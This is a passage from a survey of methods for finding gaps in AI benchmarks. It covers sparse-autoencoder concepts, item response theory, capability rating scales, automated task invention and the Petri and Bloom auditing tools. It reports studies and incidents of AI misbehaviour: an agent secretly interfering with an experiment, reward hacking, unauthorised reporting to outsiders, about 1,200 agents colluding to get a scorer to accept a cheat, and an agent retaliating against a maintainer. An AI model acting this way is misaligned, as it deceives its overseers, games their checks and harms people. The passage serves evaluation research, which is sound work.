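Two findings about SWE-bench are easier to check. Compilation and computer security were among its most underrepresented concepts, and none of the 12 software projects behind the benchmark is a compiler or a security tool. (This analysis used a different model, Qwen3-4B, and a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder.) Anyone could have noticed the same gap by reading the list of projects, but the list doesn't show whether some items concern security, since a web framework can have security faults too.

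The team looked for pairs of concepts that were rarely active together in MMLU. The pair "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict" suggested that the benchmark might lack questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis, and another pair suggested the same for the Arab Spring. A keyword search and a manual review found no MMLU questions on either event. This is the best evidence that the method can find real gaps, but people had to choose the pairs. With at least 159,000 concepts, there are more than 12 billion pairs, and most would never occur together in a sensible question.

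### Whether a missing concept is really untested

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items in each benchmark. The standard deviation was only 0.025 for coverage and 0.014 for the model score, which shows that the results don't depend on a few particular items. But a concept that is never active in the full benchmarks can't be active in a subset of them, so the test could not have exposed a false gap.

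They also repeated the analysis with Gemma 2 2B and its own autoencoder, which has about 16,000 concepts. The scores had a similar distribution, and the two models shared some themes, such as low coverage of concepts related to factual accuracy. The lists of missing concepts were less alike. The examples for Gemma include programming syntax and repeated characters, and none concerns an assistant's limits. The team says the agreement holds for themes but not for individual concepts, so a designer might write quite different new items depending on which list they used.

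For a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the concepts reported as missing from the suite is "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", even though the suite includes GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH. Either the label is wrong or the concept fails to activate on the text it describes.

The second fault is fairly well documented. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new passages similar to those that activate a concept, and checked whether the concept was active in them too. Most concepts usually were, but of 1,347 with good labels, 82 (6%) were active in at most half of the new passages, and 23 (1.7%) in at most a fifth. When people compared the new passages that didn't activate the concept with the originals, they judged 79% indistinguishable. A concept with this fault should still activate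 somewhere in a benchmark with hundreds of relevant items, but it could easily look missing if there are only a few. Since the 314 missing concepts are only 0.7% of the labelled ones, even a rare fault could account for many of them.

One reason a concept can seem missing is absorption, where a narrow concept such as "algebra" activates instead of a broader one such as "mathematics". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, warns that because of absorption, an inactive concept does not mean the information is absent.

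*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested concepts whose labels describe a meaning. These concepts failed to activate up to four times as often when the same meaning was expressed in Serbian as when it was reworded in English. A benchmark in a less common language could therefore appear to lack concepts that it tests.

The concepts a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on chance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites research in which autoencoders trained on the same data, but from different random starting points, learned substantially different concepts.

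The method can also miss a gap because a concept that the model doesn't represent can't appear on the list. This is a serious limitation for risks such as evading human oversight, since all five models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and may have only a crude concept of such behaviour, or none. Using a larger open model might help, since the model used to analyse the benchmarks doesn't have to be the one that people want to test.

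### Problems with the model gaps

The worst-performing concepts for Llama include politely rejecting requests and keeping professional boundaries. These low scores mean that Llama gave wrong answers to questions in which the concepts were active. They don't show that Llama is bad at refusing, because none of the ten benchmarks tests refusals. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that an active concept doesn't imply competence, and that a concept may score badly only because it tends to appear in hard items. Estimating each item's difficulty from many models' answers would help to determine whether difficulty explains a low score.

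Competency Gaps presents its recovery of known weaknesses as validation. AutoDetect, a system in which language models write questions to expose other models' failures, had identified weaknesses in 43 of its 116 categories. Competency Gaps found all 43 in Gemma and 42 of them in Llama, but it also flagged the other 73 categories in both models. A method that flags nearly every category will recover nearly all the known weaknesses, so this result is not evidence that the method is accurate.

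The method also flagged more than 10,000 of Gemma's roughly 16,000 concepts as model gaps. If the stated cut-off was used, Gemma got almost everything wrong whenever any of these concepts was active. That is hard to believe when several benchmarks are multiple choice, so the team may have used a different cut-off for this count.

Qwen3-4B scored badly on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names". To test this model gap directly, researchers gave it the same logic problem ten times with unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. It answered correctly eight times without names and three times with them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The experiment had no version with English names, so the cause could be names in general rather than foreign names.

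### Text clusters and capability trees

A simpler approach is to use a separate model to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then group similar items. Bohacek and colleagues object that embeddings are hard to interpret and that the resulting gaps would not reflect anything inside the model under test. The second objection makes sense for model gaps but is weaker for benchmark gaps, because whether MMLU has a question about Cuba doesn't depend on the model being tested.

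*Less is Enough* (2026) offers a proof that text clusters measure coverage less exactly than autoencoder concepts do, but it defines coverage as the activation of those concepts, so clusters could not have measured it better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, simple methods without autoencoders detected poor dataset quality about as well as autoencoders did. Finding missing topics is a different task, but this result is a good reason to try the simpler methods first.

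Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, use embeddings to find model gaps within a single benchmark. Their method builds a tree of abilities in four steps:

1. A language model describes the ability that each item requires.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering program divides the items into groups, then divides each group again, until every branch ends in a single item.
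4. A language model names each group by summarising the groups below it.

The program then searches the tree for groups where the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 60%, solving 10 of 40 items is clear evidence of a weakness, but solving 1 of 4 is not, because a model with 60% accuracy would do that badly about 18% of the time. The program also checks the subgroups, so that it doesn't report "algebra" when the model is weak only at abstract algebra. On MATH, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those on trigonometry in geometric figures.

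Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree more convincingly than Bohacek and colleagues tested their model gaps. They generated artificial results with ten known weaknesses, and EvalTree generally recovered these better than two earlier methods. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on new problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did after training on the same number of general maths problems.

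EvalTree can't find an untested topic, because a topic with no items has no branch. But it can reveal a construct that a benchmark appears to cover but doesn't actually measure. On a Chatbot Arena branch about ethical and inclusive communication, the much weaker models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the requests there were toxic, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied.

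## Inferring what benchmarks measure from patterns of answers

If the models that pass one item also tend to pass another, the two items probably draw on the same ability. From such patterns across thousands of items, researchers can learn that a large suite of benchmarks measures only a few things, or that a benchmark measures something other than its name suggests. They need only a table of which model passed which item, so they can include models whose internal activity they can't inspect.

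### The item response formula

Item response theory, which comes from human testing, is a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. In the version that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use, the probability that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

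Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability. The item's difficulty, $b_j$, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, $a_j$, determines how sharply the chance rises with ability around that point. In this invented example, the weaker model's ability is −1 and the stronger model's is 1.

| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Weaker model passes | Stronger model passes |
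|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 12% |

Items A and B are equally difficult, but A separates the two models much better. Item C is too hard to be much use for comparing them.

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) also gives the formula for several abilities. With two, it is

$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \sigma(a_{j1}\theta_{m1} + a_{j2}\theta_{m2} - b_j)$$

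Suppose a "safety" item has a discrimination of 0.3 for safety and 1.5 for reasoning, with $b_j = 0$. A model with a safety ability of 2 and a reasoning ability of −1 passes the item 29% of the time. If the two abilities are swapped, the model passes 94% of the time. Passing the item depends mostly on reasoning, even though the item is labeled "safety". The formula supplies only numbers for the abilities, so researchers name each ability by looking at which items depend on it.

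### What BenchMIRT found

*BenchMIRT*, released by the non-profit research institute Ai2 in September 2026, applies the formula for several abilities to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 items. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and ten come from Ai2's own suite of safety tests. The analysis produced two main abilities that correspond to safety and general reasoning, even though it did not use these groupings. The same two abilities appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

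Most of the benchmarks depended on the ability their designers intended. One exception was BBQ, the test of social bias, which depended much more on reasoning than on safety. In one of its questions, a grandson and grandfather try to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who is who before stereotypes matter. A low score may therefore partly reflect poor comprehension. If so, some of the high coverage of bias in *Bench-2-CoP*, which relied heavily on BBQ, comes from questions that test reasoning.

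Scores on WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also depended more on reasoning, but better reasoners scored worse. This is because Ai2 counts an answer as good if the model refuses or fails to provide the knowledge. A model can therefore score well because it lacks the knowledge, which makes the benchmark a poor test of whether a knowledgeable model would refuse to share it.

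Some benchmarks mix prompts that measure different things. Results on HarmBench's requests for phishing emails depended mainly on safety, but results on its requests for copyrighted song lyrics depended on safety much less. In WildJailbreak, results on harmful prompts were linked more closely to safety, while results on harmless prompts that test for excessive refusal were linked more closely to reasoning.

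The two abilities match the two kinds of benchmark that Ai2 chose, and Ai2 acknowledges that another mix could produce different ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks without any reasoning benchmarks and found three abilities:

- **Refusal strictness:** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless ones, and models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77).
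- **Truthfulness:** TruthfulQA belongs here, but so does Do-Not-Answer, which is supposed to test refusals.
- **Contextual harm:** AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

Together these account for 77% of the variation in the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, whereas a single "safety" ability accounts for 47%. An average of the eight scores would hide the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

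The three groups also differ in how their benchmarks score answers. All four in the refusal group use language models as judges. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two that use text matching, and the two in the truthfulness group use neither method. Some of the division may therefore come from the scoring rather than the models' behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their names for the abilities summarise statistical patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs.

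### Redundant benchmarks and shorter tests

Capability benchmarks also overlap heavily. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although the notes on the analysis swap these two figures. Some of these correlations are inflated because the models range so widely in ability. For example, METR's estimates of task length cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Two benchmarks could therefore be highly correlated over that range even if they rank this year's models differently.

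Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined what each of six benchmarks measures beyond general ability, using results for more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. A statistical model with one strong general ability and a smaller ability specific to each benchmark fitted the data well. The ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, depended strongly on how developers had tuned the model and hardly at all on the model's size. The ability specific to BIG-Bench Hard had no clear link to either. Someone trimming the suite would therefore have a better reason to keep IFEval than BIG-Bench Hard. But the benchmark an item came from only partly explained which items went together. Some of the statistical models still fitted well after the team had randomly reassigned items to benchmarks.

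To build a shorter test, designers choose the items that are most informative about the models they want to compare. The information in an item at ability $\theta$ is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)$$

For a model with an ability of 0, item A in the example above has an information value of 1, while item B has 0.0625, so it would take 16 items like B to learn as much as from one like A. Item C has a value of only 0.07 for this model, but 1 for a model with an ability of 2. Because an item's information value depends on the model's ability, an adaptive test chooses each item according to the model's answers so far.

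Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each of their three abilities and tried the tests on models they had not used to choose the items. The table shows how closely each test reproduced the full ranking of the models, compared with random sets of 25 items.

| Ability | Chosen items | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

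Choosing items carefully helped a lot only for truthfulness. For the other two, random items did nearly as well, so most of the saving came from the benchmarks' redundancy.

A designer could use BenchMIRT's estimates to make a more focused safety test by keeping the items that discriminate strongly on safety and weakly on reasoning. This would tend to remove HarmBench's copyright requests, which would leave a new coverage gap if no other benchmark in the suite tested copyright. Ai2 warns that someone could use the same estimates to remove the most informative safety items and produce a test that an unsafe model could pass. A plain average score works slightly better than BenchMIRT for ranking models by their predicted performance on random unseen items.

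### Rating what each item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines the abilities first and then rates how much of each an item requires. Of its 18 rubrics, eleven cover cognitive skills, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes, both of which can make an item harder without requiring more skill.

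Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three examples per level. On most knowledge scales, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. The average match between GPT-4o's ratings and that consensus was 0.86. The paper calls this figure an index of agreement in one place and a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because a judge that rated every item one level too high would still have a perfect rank correlation.

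A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it gets half the items right, counting only items that don't place a higher demand on any other scale. On natural-science knowledge, Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of such items right and had an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would reduce its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability unchanged. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change its ability either, which is an advantage over item response theory.

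To predict success on new items, the team trained a small program for each of 15 models, using the ratings and how easy each answer is to guess. They scored the programs by how often they gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5. The programs scored 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the items' text did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks and much lower on unfamiliar benchmarks.

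This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about what makes items hard. It is weaker evidence that the scales measure 18 separate abilities, because Zhou and colleagues got comparably good predictions from only six of them. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictions became less accurate for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, partly because the collection has too few items that are hard for these models.

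### Levels that no item reaches

The 18 scales form a reference list with levels, so they can show that a suite tests an ability only in its easy forms. Most of the 20 benchmarks require no spatial reasoning and no understanding of other minds. *Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026), a post by the ADeLe Team, the group behind the scales, reports only 343 usable items for measuring the understanding of minds, including 13 at one of the levels. It also reports a single item at one level of verbal expression.

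The post also compares what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their items require. The percentages are consistent with dividing the number of scales that a benchmark both claims and measures by the number that it claims, measures or both. The highest result is 40%, and nine benchmarks get 0%. A benchmark can get 0% even if its items require the ability it claims to measure, because it counts as measuring a scale only if its items cover a range of levels. For example, a logic test could get 0% if every item required logic at level 3.

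No item in the collection is rated above 5 on any scale, according to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a follow-up from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that covers 21 models. Yet the best models now have estimated abilities above 5 on every scale. These estimates are extrapolations. When Zhou and colleagues fit the curve for each model, they add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight. If a model's success rate has barely fallen by level 5, this point largely determines its estimated ability. The follow-up recommends defining levels 6 and above and writing very difficult items for them. Designers would have to write new rubrics first, since the current ones put everything from level 5 upwards in one category.

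Ratings can also misjudge what an item requires. In the follow-up's example, a question about the distance between two villages appears to need careful reading and geometry, but a model that already knows the distance can skip both. The 18 scales also cover only text and have no dimension for acting as an agent, so a profile can't show whether benchmarks lack items that test this.

### What patterns of answers can't show

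Item response theory can't reveal an ability that no item tests. It can also miss a tested ability, because it relies on differences between models. As the ADeLe Team explain, an ability won't account for those differences if most models have it or most lack it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 items before the analysis because the items had no valid answers or every model got the same result. The removed items would include any that every model failed, although such an item could point to a dangerous weakness the models share.

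The abilities also depend on the choice of test-takers and tests. One earlier analysis of language models found three abilities, and another found only one. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* includes humans as test-takers, and it uses four skills because a single scale of difficulty doesn't work when some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. Hardy and colleagues warn that many leaderboard entries are variants of a few base models, which biases the results towards those families.

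Human tests often have thousands of test-takers and relatively few items, whereas AI benchmarks have many items and relatively few models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. Some standard estimation tools couldn't handle large benchmarks. Faster tools could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities were unusually distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites their warning that 30 models are too few to estimate items well, and follows their advice by testing the method on data simulated from its own results.

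Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw this instability in real data. They split their models in half and chose the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of that discrimination. Adding assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised the figure to 68%. BenchMIRT's conclusions about whole benchmarks, which draw on many items, are therefore probably more reliable than its estimates for single items.

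Unrelated abilities can also look like a single ability, because companies may work on all the tested subjects at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single component captures about half the variation in its benchmark data. A second, much weaker component is associated with good results on agentic tasks and poor results on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so it may reflect Anthropic's priorities rather than an ability. This component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately.

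*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, uses a standard check for such effects on single items. It compares models of equal estimated ability from different developers and looks for items that one group passes more often. For whole abilities, Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that tests something unusual and seeing whether it follows the general pattern. But outsiders can't tell what would count as unusual without knowing the training data.

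## Searching for abilities and failures that no list contains

Reference lists contain only what somebody thought to write down, and methods based on internal concepts and patterns of answers also miss some abilities and failures. To find more of them, researchers use models to invent tasks, use models to probe other models in simulated situations, or study what AI systems do in actual use.

### Models that invent tasks

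Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built a system in which one language model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both roles. The system keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. Each round has four steps:

1. **Propose.** The scientist reads some of the archived tasks and writes a new one as a short program. The program contains two versions of the task, instructions for the subject and a scoring rule. The rule is either code that checks the answer or a call to an LLM judge.
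2. **Attempt.** The subject tries the task. The scientist sees the result and can revise the task up to five times, to correct mistakes or change the difficulty.
3. **Score.** The system tests the subject five times and records a success if it passes at least 60% of the time.
4. **Keep what is new.** The system finds the five most similar tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". The subject's result counts here too, so a familiar-looking task may stay because the subject failed it.

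With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds cost about $450 and produced 1,330 tasks that were kept, or about 34 cents each. A clustering program sorted them into 25 groups. GPT-4o passed all 41 tasks on legal texts but only 17 of the 31 on advanced mathematics. It also failed some tasks that look trivial. Asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12.

Lu and colleagues paid people with experience of language models to check the tasks, allowing up to two minutes for each. These reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores matched the reviewers' verdicts on the answers with an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines the share of the scorer's passes that reviewers agreed with and the share of reviewers' passes that the scorer also passed. Even a poor scorer can get a high F1 when most answers are right. If reviewers passed 80% of the answers,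 a scorer that passed everything would get 0.89. Lu and colleagues may have corrected for this, since an appendix describes their F1 graphs as "class-balanced".

More worryingly, the automatic pass rate hardly changed as tasks got harder, while the human-judged pass rate fell steeply. The scorer therefore missed many failures on the hardest tasks, though two minutes is very little time for a person to check such a task.

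A new task isn't necessarily important. Participants found about 37% of the results surprising, too many for surprise to be a useful filter, and a model did not reliably predict what people would find surprising. Lu and colleagues ended up choosing their examples by hand, and two of the successes they chose are doubtful. In one, GPT-4o had to describe a solid whose side view is a rectangle with a triangle on top. It described a square pyramid, gave heights of both 3 and 5, and never mentioned the block the pyramid would have to stand on. The other is a version of Einstein's riddle. The paper mentions a novel variant with 17 clues, but the one in its list of examples has 15. Those are the clues of the zebra puzzle that *Life International* printed in 1962, so GPT-4o had very probably seen the solution.

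The archive also describes what GPT-4o can and can't do, not what existing benchmarks cover. Lu and colleagues searched the web for the examples they printed, but did not compare all 1,330 tasks with existing benchmarks. Someone looking for gaps would have to make that comparison, and would find that many of the topics, such as writing code, already have plenty of tests.

The choice of scientist strongly affects which tasks the system finds. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, the system kept 2,873 tasks. Of these, 633 (22%) are in groups with "quantum" in the name, such as quantum-inspired music, while GPT-4o's own search produced no such groups. Neither set has a group for cyberattacks, biological weapons or evading human oversight. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, which would broaden the search but might still miss topics that all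 of them tend to avoid.

About 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from finished. Even a rate of zero would show only that GPT-4o had stopped producing proposals that it classified as new.

### Later systems for inventing tasks

Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, tried to make the search more systematic. They had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into ten areas and 78 abilities, write tasks for each, and check its own solutions. This produced 8,529 tasks. To avoid testing every ability, their method converts each ability's description into an embedding and predicts the model's score, $f(x)$, from the scores on abilities it has already tested. One version then tests the ability with the most uncertain prediction:

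$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in U} \text{Var}[f(x)]$$

Here $U$ is the set of abilities not yet tested. The method assumes that a model does about equally well on abilities with similar descriptions. That assumption is sensible on average, but it could make the method miss an isolated failure like GPT-4o's faulty sum, which is the kind an open-ended search should find. The 78 abilities are also fixed before testing starts, so the search still depends on a list, though one written by a model instead of people.

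*ProbeLLM* (2026) addresses two other weaknesses by grouping individual failures into recurring types and requiring verifiable evidence for each failure. Recurring types are more useful to a benchmark designer than a set of unrelated examples. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions for inventing tasks as Lu and colleagues, but as part of a system for developing new expert models. Tasks used to select or train a model are no longer a fair test of it, so designers would need to reserve some tasks for testing only.

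### Petri and Bloom

Single questions are a poor way to discover how a model behaves as an agent. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, explores behaviour in longer simulated situations. A researcher writes plain-language "seed instructions" describing a situation to investigate. An auditor model then plans an approach, plays the user and simulates the results of any tools that the target model uses. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores each transcript for traits such as deception, and the researcher reads the most concerning transcripts.

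Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Anthropic notes that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it is in a test complicates the comparison. It also says that 111 situations are too few to explore many unusual cases.

People write the seeds, so Petri mostly explores ideas close to ones somebody already had. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 seeds, including some on collusion between agents, and advises seed writers to draw on real incidents. It warns that absolute scores mean little because they depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could trigger a behaviour. The new version also makes the simulations more realistic, and as a result Claude models said they were in a test less often (a median drop of 47.3%). But some models then overlooked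 opportunities to misbehave because these were now less obvious, so a lower score could mean that a model never noticed them.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, December 2025) measures how often a known behaviour occurs. It starts with a description of the behaviour and, if available, example transcripts. One model works out how the behaviour might appear, and the system then generates scenarios to elicit it. Another model simulates the user and the tools. A judge scores the target from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and going along with a user's delusions, using three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour.

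They also labelled 40 transcripts by hand. The scores from Claude Opus 4.1, the best of 11 judges, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure could be from about 0.75 to 0.92. The 0.86 is probably a little high, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, which is useful for a measure that depends on a threshold.

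In another check, Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give each of ten models an odd habit. Bloom clearly distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. The exception was the model instructed to promote itself, which the ordinary model turned out to do about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects obvious habits, but habits that arise in training may be subtler.

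Anthropic has used Petri to help assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic combined Petri with Bloom and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, partly so that people would regard the results as neutral.

### From a finding to a repeatable test

A strange transcript shows that a behaviour can happen, but not what causes it or how common it is. In several Petri runs, models reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, a behaviour Anthropic had already seen in Claude 4. Researchers then changed one feature of the situation at a time. Models reported less often when they had less freedom to act, when the organisation's leaders were not involved, or when the wrongdoing was less serious. GPT-5's average reporting score fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05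 when it had less freedom. Some models also reported harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, so a test of moral judgement would need to include harmless cases.

The next step is to rerun the same scenario without changing it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026) explored simulated workplaces with Petri and read the transcripts themselves. When they found a convincing failure, they ran that scenario 20 times on each model and had GPT-5.5 classify the results. In one scenario, the model being tested is a research agent that objects to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did.

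Twenty runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate is about 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 runs could still interfere up to 16% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also warn against using the rates to rank models. They developed the scenario mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and other models might fail in a version nobody tried.

Bloom writes new scenarios each time it runs, even with the same settings, so its tests are not benchmarks in the strict sense. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish the settings with every result. For single-question tests, Bloom can reuse the same prompts, which makes comparisons between models fairer.

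### How much depends on the explorer

Petri's scores can change greatly depending on what the auditor reads beforehand. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested this with four pairs of auditor and target, usually with 20 runs per condition. One behaviour they measured was reward hacking, here meaning the use of an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration reduced the average score, on a scale of 1 to 10, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Giving it transcripts of the target on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairs, in one from 1.7 to 6.1.

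Slater and colleagues got most of the same increase when they supplied only the benchmark's abstract, so the transcripts themselves were not the main cause. The auditor had apparently needed better guidance on what to look for. A low score from an exploratory search may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a safe model. The increase disappeared when the team described the same behaviour differently, and neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

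An auditor can also fail to do the job at all. Safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to audit compliance with harmful instructions in two of the three conditions, so Slater and colleagues had to leave it out of that analysis. A search that relied on such a model could be weakest on the most dangerous subjects. Bloom has a similar problem with less dangerous subjects. When Gupta and colleagues compared four models in the role of user, GPT-5 barely brought out one of the planted habits, which raised the average score by about one point with GPT-5 and about six with the others.

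### Evidence from use and incidents

Real conversations contain requests that neither a researcher nor a model would invent. Researchers can label a random sample by the ability each request needs, then look for common labels that have few benchmark items. Yu and colleagues used WildChat more narrowly, to weight risks already on a list. Bick and colleagues found that measures based on chat logs tend to overcount generic activities, so labelling could easily hide an untested ability under "getting information".

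Random samples are also bad at finding rare behaviour. If something happens in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. When a sample of $n$ conversations contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Reading 30,000 conversations without finding a problem would rule out only rates above about one in 10,000, and only for problems that the reader would recognise. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) argues that even operating logs that seem comprehensive may not be enough to audit an agent, because an audit has to represent the conditions the agent will reach. It recommends adding selected tests to the logs.

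*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a more efficient way to read logs. The method compares groups of agents and directs a person to actions that are unusually common in one group, without needing a list of misbehaviours. It exposed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a coding benchmark, that let agents recover the correct solutions and inflated five models' scores. It would be less useful for finding behaviour that is equally common in every group.

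Researchers also discover abilities and failures by accident. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which AI systems surprised people who were studying something else. A much larger surprise came in July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 agents were involved, each in its own sandbox. The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it.

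A coverage table might not have revealed this gap, because interaction between several agents was the best-covered of the ten risks in the matrix Li and colleagues had compiled only a few months earlier. The incident suggests a more specific entry for whether agents that are supposed to work separately start to cooperate. The entry should also cover whether this changes with the number of agents, since a test with three or four may reveal little about how a thousand would behave.

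Smaller incidents can also suggest new tests. Lynch and colleagues mention an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. A designer could turn this into a scenario in which people reject an agent's work for good and bad reasons, and measure how often the agent retaliates. One incident is enough to justify such a test, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

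In its June progress report, METR (2026) plotted agent incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and how much it did to hide its actions. Empty areas on such a chart are hard to interpret, especially at the deceptive end, because people can report only the incidents they notice.

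## Choosing which gaps to fill first

A search for gaps usually finds far more than anyone could fill. Mercor's map alone has 17,873 work tasks with fewer than five benchmark items. Many of these don't need a benchmark, because they matter little or because no AI system is likely to do them soon. Some listed risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, are too diffuse for any set of tasks to measure. Sometimes an experiment with people would answer the question better than a benchmark.

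### When a trial is better than a benchmark

Models do very well on biology benchmarks, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models give novices this kind of help in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%).

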